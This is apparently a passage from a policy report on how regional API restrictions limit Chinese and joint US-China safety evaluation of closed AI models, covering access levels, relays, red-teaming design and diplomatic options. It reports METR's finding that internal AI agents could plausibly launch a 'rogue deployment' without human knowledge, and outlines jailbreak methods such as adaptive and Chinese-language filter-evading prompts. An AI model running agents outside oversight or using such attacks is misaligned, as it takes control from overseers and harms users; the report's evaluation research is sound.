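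An evaluator with **staff-like access** studies models that the company has not released and may never release, along with private information about how its staff use them. METR came close to this in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the companies also shared non-public information, such as how they used the models internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. A researcher with only public API access could not have investigated this.

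| Evaluator | Highest level of access to American closed models on public record |
|---|---|
| METR | Internal models, raw reasoning and private company information |
| UK AISI | Pre-release models |
| US CAISI | Pre-release models |
| Apollo Research | Pre-release models |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Released models, by an unstated route |
| Concordia AI | Released models |

There seems to be no public case of OpenAI or Anthropic giving a Chinese organisation more access than the general public has. China's official evaluators work mainly with Chinese companies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited Chinese companies to register for its 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

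The gap between the levels is becoming more important. Risks now emerge earlier, during development, according to AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). In December 2026, AISI reported from its pre-release tests that several properties that help people monitor AI systems were weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Some models also never reach the public. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 only to trusted partners, so even a perfect relay to the public API would not have let a Chinese laboratory test it.

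Limited access may also help explain why evaluators give different impressions of how dangerous the models are. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models began to complete expert-level hacking tasks in 2025, while the best model in the Shanghai laboratory's test scored only about a third of the maximum in early 2026. The tasks were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their test may not have brought out everything the models could do.

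Ending the regional blocks would give Chinese evaluators only official public access, which most Western academics already have. Any higher level of access requires an agreement with the developer. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, for example, METR marks its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 as a partnership.

Higher levels of access also come with conditions. The Future of Life Institute notes that evaluators may be able to publish independently only after the company has reviewed their findings and possibly removed some of them. An evaluator with public access can publish without anyone's approval, although the provider can close the evaluator's account.

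### What downloaded weights allow

Western evaluators have a big advantage in studying Chinese models because many of the best ones have open weights. The US government's centre downloaded and tested DeepSeek's models without DeepSeek's permission. When it published an unflattering comparison with American models, DeepSeek could not cut off its access.

An evaluator with the weights can do most of what the second level of the ladder offers, and some things that even a pre-release tester may not be able to do:

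- Run the model without the filters that a provider puts around it, and read all the reasoning it produces.
- Fine-tune it to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards.
- Examine the calculations inside the model, for example to look for signs that it is deceiving the user.
- Keep exactly the same version for years, so that other laboratories can repeat the experiment after the developer has moved on.

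Researchers in China cannot do any of this with Claude or the main GPT models. At best they can send questions and study the answers, and OpenAI or Anthropic can cut off their access at any time.

The blocks only partly explain the limits on what evaluators in China can test. American companies keep the weights of their best models private, so a professor at Stanford cannot download Claude either. But the professor can open an account, and METR can negotiate for more access.

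The divide between open and closed models doesn't exactly follow nationality either. Qwen3-max and Doubao, two of the Chinese models in version 1.5, are closed, so Western evaluators have to access them through their developers or a cloud company. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested open-weight models from Google, Meta and the French company Mistral without needing those companies' permission.

Western evaluators' advantage would shrink if Chinese companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models. Beijing has discussed limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, but Concordia judged in an October 2026 issue of its newsletter that China's new export controls were "not the end of open weight". For now, American officials can check a Chinese company's safety claims on their own computers, while Chinese officials who want to check Anthropic's claims have to rely on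 public tests, unofficial access or Anthropic's own statements.

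## What joint studies lose, and what could replace it

Chinese and American researchers collaborate on AI safety more than researchers from any other two countries, so the restrictions often divide a single team. A member in London or Boston can send all the requests to the model, but a member in Beijing then depends on that colleague for every test. None of the sources on the restrictions describes how a joint study from 2025 or 2026 divided this work, so most of the losses below are inferences from the rules and from how such research works.

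### How papers report their access

Concordia AI's 2024 survey includes some joint studies, all from before OpenAI's July 2024 block. An international group that included a professor from Shanghai Jiao Tong University studied the risks of AI agents that do scientific work. Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China built a red-teaming test for the misuse of AI in chemistry. The survey does not record who held the model accounts. It also notes that staff in the United States did the safety work of one ByteDance research team. Anthropic's ownership rule would now stop those staff from using Claude at work.

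A paper can describe in a sentence how it accessed the models it tested. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which tests whether models will try to persuade people on harmful topics, used OpenAI's API for OpenAI's models, Google's cloud for Google's and Anthropic's models, and local machines for the open-weight models.

*ViAdminShift* (2026), a Vietnamese test of whether models keep up with changed facts, lists the access route for each of its 67 models and acknowledges that one reseller does not name its supplier. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 the same 80 questions through both routes, it answered 41 correctly through the official API and 44 through the reseller, a gap that could easily arise by chance. This check cost little and gives readers more information than the model's name alone.

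If a joint paper gives only the model's name, readers cannot tell:

- whether the requests went to the official API, to Azure or to a relay, and so whether the named model answered them
- whether both partners had access, or one had to rely on the other's records
- whether the Chinese partner could repeat the experiment
- whether anyone broke the provider's terms, which matters to a laboratory that wants to copy the arrangement

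### What the team loses

Joint studies most clearly lose the ability to repeat experiments. A partner in Beijing has no ordinary way to rerun an experiment on Claude, and can rerun one on OpenAI's models only through Azure, where access is uncertain. Sources document this barrier, but none names a joint paper that it harmed.

Repetition matters because researchers cannot always make a closed model give the same answer twice. Many models have a "temperature" setting that controls how randomly they choose words, and at zero they nearly always choose the most likely word. According to *ViAdminShift*, Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards do not accept this setting. A researcher who doubts a result has to ask the question many more times, which requires an account.

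Saved answers do not fully solve the problem, because they may not show how the model produced them. *ViAdminShift* set each model's reasoning as low as the route allowed, then compared the tokens billed with the length of the visible answer to check whether the model had reasoned anyway. By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 had reasoned on 3,056 of 3,057 questions in one experiment. A partner who received only the answer text would have missed this.

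Results also go out of date quickly. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), jailbreaks succeeded 33% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 3.5% of the time on a preview of Gemini 3 Pro. A team may need to add the newer model before publishing, but the Chinese partner cannot do so if the Western partner has changed jobs or lost interest.

**Attacks in Chinese.** A Western partner can run Chinese prompts without reading Chinese, but someone has to write them and judge the answers. *Beyond English and Evasion* (2026) argues that translation cannot produce some Chinese filter-evading prompts, such as those that exploit the writing system, words that sound alike or internet slang. Writing these requires people who know the language and culture deeply. Grading has similar problems. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) presents a Chinese benchmark that tests the models used as safety judges as well as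 the models that answer.

The need for native speakers is therefore well documented. The claim that the restrictions keep enough of them away to matter is an inference, and it may be wrong because many live in supported countries.

The restrictions probably do more harm to adaptive red-teaming, in which the tester uses each answer to revise the next prompt. If each revised prompt has a 5% chance of working, the tester will need 20 attempts on average. With an account, this might take an afternoon. If the tester has to email prompts to a partner in London and gets one answer a day, it takes 20 working days. The tester could send 20 prompts at once, but could not learn from the first before writing the second. This loss is also an inference, and a partner who replies quickly would reduce it.

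The providers' own rules exclude China-based researchers from their researcher programmes. The Western partner in a joint study can apply, but it is unclear whether these programmes would let a co-author in Beijing direct the experiments.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, probably create a similar problem. Testers need access to the model to find flaws, whatever the bounty's rules on nationality.

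Joint teams may also find it harder to report flaws, though this too is an inference. A report can expose how the team found the flaw, which is a problem if the Chinese partner used a relay. The Western partner can reduce the risk by reproducing the jailbreak on an official account and reporting that test.

### What the rules say about helping a partner

The regional rules of OpenAI and Anthropic mostly concern who holds an account, where they are and who controls the organisation. They do not appear to address whether a customer in London may run prompts for a colleague in Beijing or send them the answers. OpenAI does act against people who offer access to others from unsupported countries, and Zhang and colleagues note that official terms forbid customers from reselling or redistributing API keys. Both companies have also long prohibited using their outputs to train competing models.

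The risk to the London partner therefore probably depends on how much control the partner keeps:

| What the London partner does | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Designs and runs the tests, then shares the scores | Safest, since the scores will appear in the paper anyway |
| Runs prompts written in Beijing and shares the full answers | Unclear, especially if the Chinese institution also trains models |
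| Gives the Beijing partner the API key | Breaks the rules on keys and location |
| Sets up a web page that forwards Beijing's prompts automatically | Works like a relay, so the provider could close the account |

The second case is the most useful for joint research and the hardest to settle. A team could ask the provider for written permission before starting. The London partner could more easily show the provider that it was the real customer if it had its own funding, its own research question and a record of reviewing the prompts.

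### A jailbreak study in London and Beijing

Suppose one team in London and another in Beijing want to know whether Claude is easier to jailbreak in Chinese than in English. The question is realistic, since *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) warns that a model's performance in English may not represent its performance in other languages. In that paper, attacks succeeded 14.7% of the time on GPT-5 and 11.3% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but these are averages over several languages and formats.

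The numbers in this example are invented. The two teams write 200 harmful requests in each language, pair each request with each of five jailbreaks, and try each pairing five times, for a total of 10,000 attempts (200 × 2 × 5 × 5). Suppose the true success rate is 10% in English and 20% in Chinese.

When both teams have official access, each runs the full set of prompts and they compare results. If both find that about 10% of jailbreak attempts succeed in English and 20% in Chinese, they can conclude that Claude is about twice as easy to jailbreak in Chinese and that the finding does not depend on one laboratory's set-up. The Beijing team can also revise its prompts as it goes, which gives a better idea of what a determined Chinese-speaking attacker could do.

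**Only London runs the queries.** The team can still measure the 10% and 20% figures, because Claude's answers do not depend on who wrote the prompts. But nobody has repeated the experiment independently, and if London used the wrong settings, Beijing might not notice. The attacks would probably be weaker, since the Beijing team had fewer chances to improve them. The paper should therefore treat 20% as a lower estimate of what skilled attackers could achieve.

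The worst design would have the London team test English through the official API while the Beijing team tests Chinese through a relay. In some tests, relays have lowered measured harm by about a quarter. An error of that size would reduce a Chinese rate of 20% to 15%, halving the gap with an English rate of 10%. If the relay halved the Chinese rate, the gap would disappear.

Sending the prompts in both languages through the same relay would be better. If the relay lowered both rates by a quarter, the team would measure 7.5% and 15%, and could still correctly conclude that the Chinese attacks worked twice as often. But the comparison fails if the relay substitutes a Chinese model whose safeguards work better in Chinese than in English. The team might then find that English was the weaker language.

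Retesting can make some of the study's findings usable. Suppose the Beijing team finds 60 Chinese-language attack prompts that work through the relay, and the London team tries them on the official API. If 40 work there too, those 40 reveal real flaws in Claude, however they were found. They do not show how often Chinese-language attacks succeed in general, because the London team never retested the prompts that failed through the relay. The relay's operator would also have a copy of all 60.

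If a joint study uses only open-weight models, both teams can download the same model and repeat each other's work exactly, with the same weights and settings. They can draw firm conclusions about that model and about methods, such as whether attack prompts written by native speakers work better than translated ones, but not about how often the attacks would work on Claude.

| Arrangement | What the team could conclude | What it could not conclude |
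|---|---|---|
| Official access for both | How much easier Claude is to jailbreak in Chinese, confirmed at two sites | Anything about versions it did not test |
| London runs the queries | The same comparison, on London's word | That two sites confirmed it, or how far adaptive attacks could go |
| Relay | Which prompts deserve a retest | Claude's success rates, or reliably which language is weaker |
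| Open-weight models | Results for those models, which anyone can repeat | How vulnerable Claude is |

If the two teams cannot both get official access, combining the second and last arrangements is probably the best option. The Beijing team develops its attacks on open-weight models, where it can try as many versions as it likes, and the London team tests the finished prompts on Claude. This keeps most of the benefit of adaptive work, although it will miss some attacks that would have worked only on Claude.

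### Sponsored or supervised accounts

Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers could reduce demand for relays through academic pricing and sponsored research access, in ways compatible with export controls, but they do not work out the details. A sponsored account for a laboratory in Beijing might name each user and cap requests. In a supervised version, the provider's staff could also review prompts and withhold the model's detailed reasoning.

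There is no public example of OpenAI or Anthropic offering such an account to an institution in China. Either company could try this with one or two laboratories before deciding on a general policy.

A cap on requests would address much of the concern about distillation. The 10,000 requests in the example are about 7% of the traffic that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek. But 100 laboratories making that many requests each would make a million in total, so the provider would have to cap the whole programme as well as each laboratory. The provider could also exclude institutions that train large models, though this would exclude the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

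A cap would not prevent the Chinese state from demanding the saved answers. The provider could keep the most dangerous answers on its own servers and let the laboratory read them there, but this would slow the research.

### Queries run by a co-author

Zhang and colleagues recommend that co-authors in supported regions run the official queries. This is the easiest replacement to adopt because it requires no new programme. Some teams presumably do this already, but few of their papers would show it unless they described how the team accessed the models.

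The main cost is labour. For a different purpose, Zhang and colleagues roughly estimated the cost of redoing the experiments in a paper that used a relay, assuming $50 to $500 in API fees and 40 hours of work at $50 an hour. Labour makes up at least 80% of the $2,050 to $2,500 total, so free API credits would help less than paying a research assistant at the Western university to run the tests.

The team can also make the London researchers' results easier for their Beijing colleagues to check. The London researchers could save each answer with its date, settings, token count and exact model version. Their Beijing colleagues could include some unmarked duplicate prompts to see whether the results are consistent. A third laboratory in a supported country could rerun a random 5% of the requests (500 in the example).

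This arrangement limits distillation because the account belongs to a known customer, who can refuse suspicious requests. Some risk remains because the Beijing team needs to read the answers to judge them, and 10,000 answers could be useful for training. The London team could share only the answers that the Beijing team needs to grade, or let the Beijing team read them on a screen without downloading them.

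### Identity checks run by the provider

Zhang and colleagues also ask providers for "lightweight verification endpoints" that would let researchers check a model's identity independently, but they do not specify a design. One possibility is a public service that gives the official model's answers to a small, fixed set of test questions, so that researchers can compare them with a relay's answers.

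Such a service would carry little risk of distillation, because a few hundred short answers are almost useless for training. No major provider seems to have built one for researchers in unsupported regions.

OpenAI and Anthropic have an obvious reason not to offer a reliable test of relays, because it would help customers find the honest ones and so make relays more attractive. Dishonest relays could also learn to recognise the test's fixed questions. The provider could change the questions often or, as Liu and colleagues proposed, digitally sign each answer, but signatures would also make honest relays easier to trust.

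The checks would be more useful if they were available only to journals and conferences. An author could submit the relay's address and saved answers, and the conference could ask the provider whether they matched the named model. But few authors would volunteer if the provider could then close the relay's accounts or penalise the authors.

### Attested hardware

Some chips can prove which software they are running. The method, called attestation, uses a protected part of the chip known as a trusted execution environment. It works roughly like this:

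1. The chip computes a hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the model's weights or the software around them.
2. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The user checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the model's developer published.

A hash check would detect whether a relay had replaced a large open-weight model with a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues recommend this check for open-weight models when a study does not need the most capable closed ones. Cai and colleagues had earlier evaluated it for open-weight models. The check would help a university that has to rent a large model because it cannot afford to run one.

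In principle, Anthropic could do the same for Claude, because publishing a hash does not reveal the weights. The chip would have to be in the data centre that runs Claude, and its proof would have to reach the customer through the relay. Anthropic would therefore need to design the system, and it would face the same objection, that it was making relays more trustworthy.

Attestation doesn't address distillation, because it shows which model gave an answer but not who asked for it or what they plan to do with it. This limitation hardly matters for open-weight models, because the developer has already published the weights.

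### Testing in a third country

A laboratory in Singapore could hold the account and host researchers from both China and the West. Singapore is a supported location, and researchers from rival countries have already met there. To use Claude, the laboratory would have to be independent of Chinese control.

No source proposes exactly this. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes the closest precedent, a joint exercise that tested models in many languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. Its aims were to agree on a common method and to compare automated grading with human grading, not to give Chinese institutions access.

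In the exercise, safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, and protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Mandarin, Cantonese and some other languages, models sometimes gave a warning and then provided part of the harmful instructions anyway. An automated judge could easily misclassify such an answer as a refusal, so the team would want native speakers to check a sample, which researchers from China could do during a visit.

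The host could address much of the concern about distillation by keeping the raw answers on site and letting visitors take home only scores and approved examples. It could also keep the account open after the visitors left and run any extra tests that reviewers requested. But travel is expensive, visas take time, and Anthropic might still refuse if it thought the real customer was an institution in China. The host would need a written agreement with the provider.

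### The US-China dialogue

Governments could also help, though US-China talks on AI have not publicly dealt with researchers' access so far. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to an intergovernmental AI dialogue during Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May 2026. The two governments had last formally discussed AI risks in May 2024, in talks that led to an agreement that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons.

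China and the United States held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to China's Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The presidents then confirmed the dialogue during Xi's visit to Washington. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Both governments said it would cover risks and benefits and promised a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to their statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

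The two governments planned the next exchange for November. As of 17 November they had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, Caixin published Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) with a caption describing the exchange as due that month. There seems to be no public report that it took place.

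Some Chinese scholars have made proposals that come close to research access. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggested technical exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises based on AI risk scenarios. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University called for both sides to share evaluation methods and red-teaming, and warned against using security as a general reason to restrict scientific exchange. These are the scholars' own views, not Chinese government policy.

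Sharing a method is much easier than sharing a model. In April 2024, the World Digital Technology Academy released two standards for testing the security of AI models and applications. Their writers and reviewers included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Baidu, Tencent and Ant Group, according to Concordia AI. American and Chinese companies could therefore agree on how to test a model while Anthropic kept Claude out of China.

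US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the November talks to cover testing advanced systems before release, according to EconoTimes, though China's summary did not list this topic. Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

The governments could, for example, agree on a set of tests, run them on their own countries' models and exchange the scores. They would not have to share any model outputs, so this would be of very little use to anyone trying to distill a model. But each side would have to trust the other's results, which would be harder for China because it cannot run Claude itself.

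The incident channel might also give researchers a way to report serious flaws. A laboratory in Beijing could tell a Chinese agency about a dangerous jailbreak, and the agency could warn Washington without naming the laboratory. But nobody has said the channel would accept such reports. According to EconoTimes, the governments have not explained who will staff it or what counts as an incident.

Experts disagree about how much progress to expect. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel polled seven former US officials who had taken part in dialogues with China and six people involved in unofficial talks or AI safety. They rated 12 possible topics. The former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The second group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The sample is very small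 and came largely from Kimmel's own contacts.

The topics that did best on feasibility and value together were weapons of mass destruction, biosecurity controls on models, non-state actors and nuclear risk. A proposal for research access might therefore have a better chance if it began with one of these. For example, the two sides could first jointly test whether safeguards against biological weapons work in Chinese, and leave general access to Claude for later. Such a narrow test would raise less worry about distillation, but officials would have to handle the model's answers very carefully.

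Supporters of the talks also see benefits for American security. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former US officials who say the talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. That approach leaves little room for wider access to American models.

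Distillation could easily derail any agreement on access. Kimmel lists it among the critics' objections and wants disputes over issues such as export controls to be handled in economic channels, apart from the safety talks. But the first AI session took place within the trade consultations, where economic disputes and safety are hard to separate.

A simple promise not to distil would probably achieve little. In 2015 the United States and China agreed not to support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel describes that agreement as short-lived and unenforceable, because it depended on proving intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge. A limit on the number of requests would be easier to enforce, since the provider can count them.
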